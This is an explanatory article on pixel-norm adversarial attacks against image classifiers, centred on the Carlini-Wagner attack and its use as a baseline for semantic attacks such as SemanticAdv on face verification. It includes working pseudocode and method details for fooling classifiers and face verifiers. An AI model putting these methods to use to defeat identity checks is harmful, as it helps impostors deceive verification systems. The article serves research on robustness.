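# Carlini-Wagner and other L_p pixel attacks as the baseline for judging semantic adversarial attacks

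## Adversarial examples, pixel norms and semantic edits

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, while people still read the input correctly. Most research concerns images, and most methods change pixel values by amounts that viewers rarely notice. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2016, is among the best known of these methods. Semantic attacks, a later group, change something a person can name, such as hair colour or a pair of glasses, and allow whatever pixel changes that requires. Researchers who propose a semantic attack often run CW on the same model for comparison.

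### Classifiers and attackers

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has red, green and blue values at every pixel, so its list has 37,632 entries, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The network uses these numbers to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

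Training adjusts a model's weights using the gradient of a loss with respect to those weights. The loss is a number that is large when the model is wrong. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the 37,632 input values. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates.

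An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one made with little or none, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a system against the worst case. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also defend it on the ground that an attacker without access can train a substitute model, attack that, and try the results on the real target. An adversarial example that works on a model it wasn't made for is said to transfer.

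### Face verification

Much of the evidence on semantic attacks comes from face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. A network converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same face. The system declares a match if the distance between the embeddings is below a threshold.

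The operator sets that threshold by choosing a false-positive rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system may wrongly accept. For a 101-layer ResNet, *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reports a threshold distance of 1.24 at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, 1.05 at three in 10,000, and 0.60 at one in 10,000. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 98.8% at the loosest setting to 92.8% at the strictest. A threshold distance chosen for one network means little for a different network. At a rate of one in 1,000, the thresholds of the four networks in the study ranged from 1.18 to 1.47.

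To impersonate someone, the attacker alters a photograph of one person until its embedding falls within the threshold of another's. This is a targeted attack whose target is a person rather than a label. The attacker uses a threshold to decide when the image is good enough, and whoever tests the image uses one to decide whether it passes. Qiu and colleagues call the corresponding false positive rates the generation FPR (G-FPR) and the test FPR (T-FPR). An image within 0.60 of its target easily passes a test with a threshold of 1.24, so a success rate on a face verifier is hard to interpret without both rates. Qiu and colleagues write the generation threshold as κ (kappa), which Carlini and Wagner use for the margin by which the wrong class must outscore the others.

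People attack such systems for money. NIST cites more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of ID.me, a US service, in the second half of 2020. The methods included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

### Measuring a change in pixels

A pixel-wise attack can change every pixel independently, so the total change must be kept small. Its size is nearly always measured with an L_p norm, which for changes v_1 to v_n is (|v_1|^p + ... + |v_n|^p)^(1/p). Three cases matter in practice. L_2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L_infinity is the largest single change. L_0 is the number of values that changed, regardless of how much. Carlini and Wagner count pixels for L_0, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds one to the total. An earlier attack counted each colour separately, so the same pixel would add three.

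Suppose every value in the same 112 by 112 image changes by 4/255, which is four steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. L_infinity is then about 0.0157, and L_2 is 0.0157 times the square root of 37,632, or about 3.0. If instead only 2,500 pixels of hair are recoloured, with each of their three values changing by 0.3, L_infinity is 0.3 and L_2 is 0.3 times the square root of 7,500, or about 26.

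| Change | L_0 (pixels) | L_2 | L_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 4/255 | 12,544 | 3.0 | 0.016 |
| 2,500 hair pixels move by 0.3 per channel | 2,500 | 26 | 0.3 |

Published tests commonly limit the L_infinity norm of a perturbation to 8/255, or 0.031. The new hair colour exceeds this limit almost tenfold. Its L_2 norm is also more than four times 6.1, the norm produced by changing every value in the image by 8/255. Yet the picture may still look like a natural photograph of someone with dyed hair. The hair edit is smaller than the uniform change only in L_0, and it still alters a fifth of the image.

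### The first two methods

Researchers had fooled linear spam filters with altered messages by 2004. The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who looked for the smallest change r, in L_2, that would make a network give image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖_2, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

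The condition on the label makes this problem very hard to solve directly, so they moved it into the quantity to be minimised, which became c·|r| plus the loss for the label l. They then searched for a value of c that gave a close image with the wrong label. They did the minimising with box-constrained L-BFGS, a version of the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS that keeps each value inside its permitted range (the "box").

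On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the changes it found for one small network averaged 0.058 per pixel and reduced that network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused the same network no errors, so the direction of the change mattered much more than its length. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, which was the first evidence of transfer.

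L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

change = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input).

Each pixel value moves up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss, so the L_infinity norm of the change is ε. On MNIST with ε at 0.25, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. Changes of this size are visible, but the digits stay readable.

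Goodfellow and colleagues explain why so crude a step works by starting with a purely linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the L_infinity norm of the change stays at ε. For the 112 by 112 image, with ε at 4/255 and an average weight of 0.01, the shift is about 5.9, easily enough to reorder logits of 2, 1 and 0. Real networks are not linear, but they argued that designers build them to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train, and the method's success on real networks supports that view.

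### Smallest change or fixed budget

The two early methods have different goals, and most later pixel attacks share one or the other. L-BFGS is a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that succeeds. The fast gradient sign method is a fixed-budget attack, which sets a limit ε on the size of the change and tries to increase the model's loss as much as possible within it. The standard fixed-budget attack today is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, moves the image back inside the limit if necessary.

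*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than a hundred implementations of pixel attacks, points out that researchers score fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks differently. They report the success rate at the chosen limit for a fixed-budget attack, and the mean or median size of the successful change for a minimum-norm attack. The median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The two measures cannot be compared directly, but if researchers record the size of each successful change, they can calculate the success rate at any limit ε as the share of images whose change is no larger than ε.

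CW is a minimum-norm attack. It minimises the size of the change plus a weighted term for how far the model is from giving the wrong answer, and it sets no limit on the size. Many papers still describe it as "L_p-bounded". Qiu and colleagues do so, although in their experiments a penalty on pixel differences restrained CW, while two fixed-budget attacks had a hard limit of 8 out of 255. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) lists CW among norm-bounded attacks but gives its formula as a minimisation with no bound.

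Loosely calling CW bounded can mislead readers who are comparing attacks, because they will assume that it achieved a 100% success rate within some small limit. An attacker with no limit on pixel changes could paste in a photograph of the target person and succeed every time, so CW's success rate means little without the sizes of its changes.

### Semantic attacks, and two with one name

A semantic attack does not limit the L_p norm of the change, but people must still recognise the image correctly. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, formally define the goal as finding an image that human vision assigns to the same object as the original but the model labels differently. No one can write human vision as a function, so every semantic attack needs a stand-in for it. Hosseini and Poovendran relied on the observation that people recognise objects by shape more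 than by colour. They converted each image to hue, saturation and brightness, then shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, leaving brightness unchanged. If the model still answered correctly, they drew new shifts, up to 1,000 times. The method needs no gradients or other knowledge of the model beyond its answers.

Qiu and colleagues instead use an image-editing network to change one labelled attribute of a face, such as hair colour or eyeglasses. Their attack then searches blends of the original and edited faces for one that the verifier mistakes for the target person.

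Both methods are called SemanticAdv. Qiu and colleagues use the name for their attribute-editing method. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019), which presents a more selective recolouring attack, uses it for the hue-and-saturation shift, as does the 2020 paper on filters. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on human viewers, calls the colour shift SemAdv, and *Natural Color Fool* (2022) calls it SAE. If a results table lists SemanticAdv beside other recolouring attacks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, two standard sets of object photographs, the name almost certainly refers to the colour shift. From here on, SemanticAdv means Qiu and colleagues' method.

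### Why a new attack needs a baseline

An attack's success rate depends on the model as well as the attack. Hosseini and Poovendran changed the colours of CIFAR-10 images and cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, but undefended networks fail easily. Their second result is more informative because the network had been trained to withstand small worst-case pixel changes. Its accuracy still fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, which suggests that its resistance to pixel attacks does not extend to colour changes.

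Carlini and Wagner proposed their attack (CW) as a baseline for testing defences. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but CW succeeded against it every time. The earlier attacks had been too weak to show that the defence did not work. In a paper on a semantic attack, CW is instead the known attack against which readers judge the new one. If CW also fools the model on every image, the new attack's high success rate is mostly evidence that the model is easy to fool. If a defence stops CW but not the semantic attack, the defence probably depends on some feature of pixel noise. The baseline cannot settle which images look more natural, because that is a question for human viewers, and comparing the size of the changes would be pointless because only CW tries to keep them small.

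Comparing semantic attacks with a pixel baseline assumes that the baseline ran properly. Cinà and colleagues found that researchers habitually compare new attacks with older ones on different models, with different code and with unequal amounts of computation. The choice of code alone can decide the outcome. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest changes that any tested attack had found, with 100% as the best possible score. One strong L_1 attack (L_1 is the sum of the absolute changes) scored 90.9% in its original implementation and about 26% in a popular software library. By default, the library restarted the attack from five random points instead of one, so the attack used up its allowed model queries before it could try smaller changes.

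## How the Carlini-Wagner attack works

CW is a family of three attacks, one each for L_0, L_2 and L_infinity. The L_2 attack is the core, because the L_0 attack runs it repeatedly and the L_infinity attack reuses most of its parts. In *l2_attack.py*, the code for the L_2 attack, Carlini (2016) recommends this version as the primary attack for testing defences.

### From a constraint to a penalty

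CW starts from the same problem as the L-BFGS attack, which is to find the smallest change δ that makes the model give image x a chosen wrong label t.

Gradient descent cannot use the condition on the label directly. The label stays the same over whole regions of possible images and then switches at a boundary, so it gives no hint of which way the boundary lies. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that changes gradually and falls to zero or below when the model's label becomes t. They then minimise

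D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ),

where D is the distance and the positive constant c sets how much f counts against it. For some value of c, they argue, this sum has the same best solution as the original problem.

The L-BFGS attack used the same setup, with the ordinary training loss as f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f. In the table, F_t is the probability of the target class and Z_t is its logit. "Max F" and "max Z" are the highest probability and the highest logit among the other classes. A superscript plus sign means that negative values become zero, and softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is a smooth version of the same operation.

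| Function | Formula | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy loss for t, minus 1 | probabilities |
| f2 | (max F − F_t)⁺ | probabilities |
| f3 | softplus(max F − F_t) − log 2 | probabilities |
| f4 | (0.5 − F_t)⁺ | probabilities |
| f5 | −log(2F_t) | probabilities |
| f6 | (max Z − Z_t)⁺ | logits |
| f7 | softplus(max Z − Z_t) − log 2 | logits |

The entries for f1 and f5 correct the printed formulas, which cannot be right. Carlini and Wagner print f1 as 1 minus the loss, and Carlini's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), repeats it. The cross-entropy loss for t is −log F_t, so minimising the printed f1 would make the target less likely. The printed f5 is −log(2F_t − 2), which is undefined because F_t is never above 1 and 2F_t − 2 is therefore never positive.

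Both mistakes look like leftovers from an earlier version of the paper, whose functions were designed for an untargeted attack that lowers F_s, the probability of the correct class s. The early f1 was 1 minus the loss for s, and the early f5 was −log(2 − 2F_s). Both have the right sign for lowering F_s. Replacing 1 − F_s with F_t turns the early f5 into −log(2F_t), which reaches zero when the target's probability is one half. The corrected f1 reaches zero at the same point if its logarithm is base 2.

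### A linear example

A model simple enough to solve by hand shows what c does. Suppose another class leads the target by 2 logits, and each unit of distance s in the most effective direction cuts that lead by 4. The L_2 attack uses the squared distance, so with f6 it minimises

s² + c · max(2 − 4s, 0).

While the other class leads, the slope of this sum is 2s − 4c, which is zero at s = 2c. At c = 0.1 the minimum is at s = 0.2, where the other class still leads by 1.2, so the attack fails. At c = 0.25 the minimum is at s = 0.5, where the target ties with the other class, and the attack succeeds. f6 is already zero at an exact tie, and slightly more distance puts the target ahead. Raising c further does not move the minimum, because beyond s = 0.5 the second term is zero and extra distance only increases the first.

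With two classes, by contrast, cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(lead)), which keeps falling after the target has overtaken the other class, so the best s keeps growing with c.

| c | Best s with f6 | Best s with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 (fails) | 0.16 (fails) |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 (fails) |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.19 |

In this model, setting c too high does not enlarge the perturbation when the attack uses f6, but with cross-entropy it makes the perturbation more than twice as large as necessary.

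The final attack adds one parameter to f6, the confidence κ (kappa):

f(x') = max(max Z − Z_t, −κ).

The function now keeps falling until the target leads by κ logits. With κ = 1 in the linear example, the attack must reach s = 0.75, which it first does at c = 0.375. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they want the smallest change, and raise it when they want an image that another model is also likely to misread. Because κ is measured in logits, its effect depends on the network. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would leave the labels the same, but κ = 1 would then require only a tenth of the extra distance.

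### Keeping pixel values valid

Most optimisers, unlike box-constrained L-BFGS, do not keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to add this limit.

Projection takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves any value outside the range back to its edge. Unlike PGD, it imposes no L_p limit. It can work badly with optimisers that use momentum, which carry part of each step over into the next, because projection changes the image without updating the optimiser's stored state.

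Clipping lets the variable go out of range and cuts it back only when computing f. This avoids the problem with momentum but creates flat spots. Once a value is well above 1, small changes to it don't affect the clipped image, so the gradient of f with respect to that value is zero and doesn't move it back into range.

The third way is to optimise a different variable, w, that can take any value, and to compute each pixel value from it:

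x'_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1).

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x'_i lies between 0 and 1. A mid-grey value of 0.5 corresponds to w = 0, and a value of 0.9 to w = 1.10. Pure black would correspond to w = −∞, so Carlini's code first shrinks the range of pixel values slightly, which puts a black pixel at about w = −7.6.

Any general optimiser can now do the minimising. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which scales each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient. All three found equally good images, but an early version of the paper reports that Adam was nearly ten times faster. The scaling matters because tanh is almost flat near black and white, so the raw gradient there is tiny. Even so, at the code's learning rate of 0.01, a black pixel takes more than 500 steps to rise above 0.02. This helps explain why the attack needs so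 many steps on MNIST, where most of each image is black.

### Comparing the loss functions

Carlini and Wagner tested all 21 combinations of function and method on 1,000 random instances. For each instance they tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam at each. The table gives the mean L_2 distance on MNIST for a randomly chosen target class, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. The functions ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

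| Function | Tanh variable | Clipping | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| f2 | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f5 | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
| f6 | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| f7 | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

The means cover only successful attacks. f2 succeeded on fewer than half of the instances, presumably the easy ones, so its mean of 3.22 does not make it the best function. Among the functions that always succeeded, f6 gave the smallest changes with each of the three methods. With f6, projection did slightly better than the tanh variable, at 3.41 against 3.47, so the strength of CW comes from the loss and the search rather than from tanh.

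f2, f3 and f4 fail because they depend on the target's probability, which barely changes near the original image and changes steeply near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from original images to adversarial ones and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve. If another class leads by 20 logits, for example, the target's probability is about 2 in a billion, and cutting the lead to 19 raises it to about 6 in a billion. For so small a change to matter against the distance term, c must be enormous, but the same c is far too large near the boundary. The constants that worked for f4 averaged about a million. A loss based on the logit margin avoids this problem because the margin falls steadily, here from 20 to 19, so one value of c can work for the whole path.

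In *nn_robust_attacks*, the page that accompanies the code, Carlini (2016) tells users to supply a model without its softmax layer. Supplying probabilities by mistake turns f6 into f2. The L_0 code, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), stops with an error if the model's outputs look like probabilities, but the L_2 code has no such check.

The evidence against cross-entropy is weaker than it looks in the table. Carlini calls cross-entropy the worst performer, referring to f1, which produced images about 25% further from the originals than f6 did. But the corrected f1 and f5 are both cross-entropy, apart from constants that don't change which image is best, and f5's distances were within about 3% of f6's. The experiment probably used some other formula for f1. Carlini reports that its gradient averaged only 2^−20 near the original image, whereas the gradient of −log F_t is large where F_t is small.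 A function such as log(1 − F_t) would behave as reported, but neither text gives the formula used in the code. The ablation is good evidence for using logits instead of raw probabilities. On undefended networks, it shows only a small advantage for the logit margin over properly computed cross-entropy, although the choice mattered much more against defensive distillation.

These distances should not be compared with the main results either. The mean of 3.47 for f6 is about twice the 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner report elsewhere for the same kind of attack on MNIST. Perhaps the ablation lists squared distances, which the L_2 code minimises. The square of 1.76 is 3.1, and the figures for the easiest targets fit about as well, but those for the hardest do not. The sample script *test_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) takes the square root before printing the distance.

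### Choosing c

On a real network, unlike the linear model, a large c worsens the results even with f6. Carlini ran the attack on MNIST with fixed values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found images farther from the original.

The reason is the path that gradient descent takes. With a large c, the first steps almost ignore distance and follow the gradient of f. In the linear example, with c = 100 and plain gradient descent that moves by 0.01 times the gradient, the first step goes to s = 4, eight times the distance needed. Now f is zero, so the distance term pulls the image back by 2% a step, along the same line, to the right place. A real network's boundary is curved, so an image that has gone far past it may come back to a part of the boundary that is further from the original. Adam takes smaller steps, but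 it also moves in whatever direction lowers f fastest.

Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of the cases they tested, this gave a distance within 5% of the best that any c could achieve, and in 98% it was within 30%. Carlini's code starts at 0.001, multiplies c by ten until the attack succeeds, and then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. In the linear example, where success needs c of at least 0.25, its nine attempts would be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.269 and 0.241. Of these, 0.269 is the smallest that succeeds.

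### Restarts, rounding and the full procedure

Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change improves the image even though an adversarial example closer to the original exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner reduce this risk by restarting from several random points in a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the early version of the paper, restarts reduced the mean distance between the original images and their adversarial examples by 12%.

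The last step is rounding. The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per value. Earlier attacks could ignore rounding because they changed values by far more than one level, but CW has to account for it because its changes are much smaller. On ImageNet, its untargeted L_2 attack needed a mean distance of only 0.32. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 colour image, that is about a sixth of a level each, and rounding would erase every change. The actual changes are uneven, so some survive. If rounding undoes the attack, Carlini and Wagner search nearby images with whole-number levels, changing one pixel value at a time. Carlini says this repair never failed, and all the reported success rates are for rounded images.

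The following pseudocode describes the targeted L_2 attack with the settings in Carlini's code. That code leaves out the rounding step and the random restarts, and the pseudocode adds only the rounding step.

```
input: image x (values 0 to 1), target class t, confidence kappa
best = none;  c = 0.001;  low = 0;  high = infinity

repeat 9 times:
    w = arctanh(0.9999995 * (2x - 1))      # start at the original
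    success = false
    repeat 10,000 times:
        x' = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2             # always a valid image
        Z = logits of the model for x'
        lead = (largest Z[i] with i != t) - Z[t]
        if lead <= -kappa:
            success = true
            if best is none or x' is closer to x than best:
                best = x'
        loss = squared_L2(x' - x) + c * max(lead, -kappa)
        update w with one Adam step on loss
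    if success:  high = c
    else:        low = c
    if high is infinite:  c = 10 * c
    else:                 c = (low + high) / 2

round best to 256 levels; repair it by greedy search if needed
return best
```

The attack returns the successful adversarial example found during the run that is closest to the original image, so the result is no worse if the last few steps drift away from the decision boundary.

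Nine values of c with 10,000 steps each make 90,000 gradient steps for one image and one target, and the ablation used 200,000. Software libraries often use far fewer by default. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *carlini wagner* module uses five values of c and at most 1,000 steps for each, or 5,000 in all. Carlini found that Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so shorter runs are often adequate. However, five values leave little room to refine c after the first success. A paper that reports CW distances without these settings omits information that affects the results. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also argues that the number of steps makes CW impractical for training a model on adversarial examples.

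### The L_0 attack

L_0 counts changed pixels, and a count has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner get round this by elimination. Their L_0 attack starts with permission to change every pixel and repeats four steps:

1. Run the L_2 attack on the pixels that may still change.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributed to lowering f, by multiplying the size of its change by the gradient of f at that pixel.
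3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value.
4. Start the next round from the image just found, which is usually close to the new solution.

When the L_2 attack can no longer succeed, the L_0 attack returns the last successful image. No changed pixel in that image is easy to restore to its original value, but changing a different, smaller set of pixels might also fool the classifier.

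When the attack ignored the gradient in step 2 and froze the pixels that had changed least, its results had 1.5 times as many changed pixels. However, the rule printed in the paper picks the pixel with the lowest product of gradient and change. A helpful change lowers f, so its product is negative, and the rule taken literally would freeze the most useful pixel. Carlini's L_0 code uses absolute values, as the paper's explanation requires. It also freezes several pixels per round to save time, up to ten in the first round on a 32 by 32 image.

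Choosing c is simpler than in the L_2 attack. The paper's version starts c at a very low value, such as 0.0001, and doubles it after each failure, up to about 10 billion.

The main alternative under L_0 was JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack by Papernot and colleagues, which works in the opposite direction. It starts with no changed pixels and repeatedly adds the pair of pixels that most favours the target class until the label changes. Carlini and Wagner argue that elimination is better informed because it evaluates each pixel as part of a change that already works, whereas JSMA must select pixels before it is clear which will be useful later.

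### The L_infinity attack

The L_infinity norm has a gradient, but it works poorly for gradient descent because only the largest change affects the norm. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. A step reduces the first change, but the f term can increase the second in the same step. The next step does the reverse, and this can repeat indefinitely with hardly any progress.

Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

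minimise c · f(x + δ) + the sum over all i of (|δ_i| − τ)⁺.

The printed formula omits the absolute value, but the norm requires it. The attack now reduces all of the large changes together. The threshold τ starts at 1, which allows any change. Whenever the attack finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. After each failure, it doubles c and tries again, as in the L_0 attack, and it stops if it still cannot find a solution.

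Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.013, the mean result on CIFAR-10, takes about 42 reductions of 10% each. The step size also limits precision, since the smallest achievable threshold may lie anywhere between the last value that succeeded and the next one down.

### Results on undefended models

Carlini and Wagner attacked three classifiers: a small network for MNIST with 99.5% accuracy, another for CIFAR-10 with 85% accuracy, and Inception v3, a large pretrained network, for ImageNet. They used 1,000 images for each. An attack succeeded if the model returned the target label, however large the change to the image. All three CW attacks succeeded every time.

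The distance depends heavily on the target class. It takes less to turn a 4 into a 9 than into a 0. Carlini and Wagner report three figures:

- In the average case, they choose the target at random from the wrong classes.
- In the best case, they attack every wrong class and keep the easiest for each image.
- In the worst case, they attack every wrong class and keep the hardest.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 targets instead of trying them all. Their ImageNet results replace the best case with an untargeted attack, which is roughly a quick way to compute it, and the worst case with an attack that targets the class the model considers least likely. If the model already misclassifies an image, the best-case distance is zero, so a weak classifier makes the attack's best-case results look better. That would apply to about 15% of CIFAR-10 images. For ImageNet, they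 used only images that the model had classified correctly.

The table gives L_2 distances. DeepFool, the strongest earlier L_2 attack in the comparison, treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest decision boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with the best-case results.

| L_2 attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
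|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| CW, best case or untargeted | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| CW, average case | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| CW, worst case or least likely class | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |

On ImageNet, CW needed only about a third of DeepFool's distance to produce any wrong label, but slightly more than DeepFool's distance to produce a randomly chosen one. Comparing a targeted CW attack with an untargeted rival would therefore reverse the ranking. The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks is larger under L_0, where CW changed an average of 48 pixels to produce any wrong label, 410 to produce a random target, and 5,200 to produce the least likely class.

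The next table gives average-case results for the other two norms. Under L_infinity, the attack is compared with the fast gradient sign method and an iterative version that takes many small steps. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which each of these methods succeeded, which makes them comparable with a minimum-norm attack. JSMA appears in two forms because some researchers compute it from logits and others from probabilities. Brackets again show success rates below 100%.

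| Norm and attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_0: CW | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L_0: JSMA from logits | 56 | 58 | (0%) |
| L_0: JSMA from probabilities | 45 | 110 | (0%) |
| L_infinity: CW | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L_infinity: fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| L_infinity: iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

JSMA scores zero on ImageNet because it searches over pairs of pixels, and an ImageNet image has too many pairs for it to run. The 410 pixels that CW changed are about 0.5% of an ImageNet image, while 16 pixels are 2% of an MNIST digit, so ImageNet was easier to attack relative to image size.

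CW had a large advantage under L_0 and L_2 but only a small one over the iterative gradient sign method under L_infinity. Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer examples for every norm and dataset, but in their best-case results on CIFAR-10, the iterative method's L_infinity distortion was 0.0078 and CW's was 0.0092. They also say that on ImageNet they could obtain any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is a change of one level, or 0.004. That matches the mean distortion for untargeted attacks, but the mean was 0.006 for a random target and 0.01, or two to three levels, for the least likely class.

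The smallest change that makes a network classify an image as a particular digit evidently has little to do with that digit's shape. Carlini and Wagner ran CW on an entirely black image, targeting each digit in turn, and none of the digits were recognisable in the results. When Papernot et al. had tried this with JSMA, a viewer could clearly recognise a 0, 2, 3 and 5.

For *Feature Squeezing*, a paper about detecting adversarial examples, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran the original CW code on different networks, with 100 images per dataset. The L_0 and L_infinity versions succeeded on at least 99% of images on every dataset, and so did the L_2 version on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, against a small network called MobileNet, the L_2 version succeeded 90% of the time when the target was the next class in the list and 97% when it was the least likely class. Whether CW always succeeds therefore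 depends on the model and the settings. The attacks were also slow. On CIFAR-10, the L_2 version took 10 seconds per image, the L_infinity version 225 and the L_0 version 367, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepFool and 0.02 for the fast gradient sign method.

Xu and colleagues measured every attack in all three norms. These are the results for the three CW attacks on ImageNet, with the next class as the target:

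| CW version | Share of pixels changed | L_2 | L_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_0 | 0.3% | 6.8 | 0.90 |
| L_2 | 32% | 0.67 | 0.019 |
| L_infinity | 85% | 1.3 | 0.006 |

Each version of the attack makes the smallest change only when measured in its own norm. The L_0 attack changed about 150 pixels but moved at least one value across most of its range, and its L_2 distance was ten times that of the L_2 attack. If a results table lists "CW" without naming the norm, readers can't tell which of these very different changes the attack made.

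## Why the attack became the reference, and which pixel attack to run now

CW earned much of its reputation by defeating one defence, defensive distillation. Between 2016 and 2018 it became the test that researchers expected a new defence to pass. Newer pixel attacks find smaller changes with much less computation, although the L_2 version of CW still comes close to the best of them on undefended networks.

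### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same design. During training, both divide their logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. The first network learns from ordinary labels, and the second learns from the first network's output probabilities. When deployed, the second network no longer divides its logits by T.

Training fits the divided logits to the data, so the undivided ones grow roughly T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation at T = 100 raised the mean L_1 norm of the logits from 5.8 to 482. If the correct class leads by 5 logits in an ordinary network and by 500 in the distilled one, the runner-up's probability falls from about 0.7% to about 10^−217. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the computer stores the probability as zero. Gradients that pass through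 the softmax usually become zero as well, so an attack that uses them has no direction to follow.

In the defence's original tests on MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at a temperature of T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. CW takes its gradient from the logits, before the softmax, and succeeded on every image at T = 100. Its mean L_2 distance on MNIST had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). The table gives mean distances for a randomly chosen target.

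| CW version | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L_2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L_infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the L_2 and L_infinity distances by about 80%. The changes were still tiny, since an L_2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each color value by less than three of its 256 levels.

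### Whether it took a sophisticated attack

Carlini and Wagner also got an older attack, L-BFGS, to work on distilled networks by giving it the logit-based loss. They note that dividing the logits by T again would also restore its gradients. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, go further and argue that any simple targeted attack is enough.

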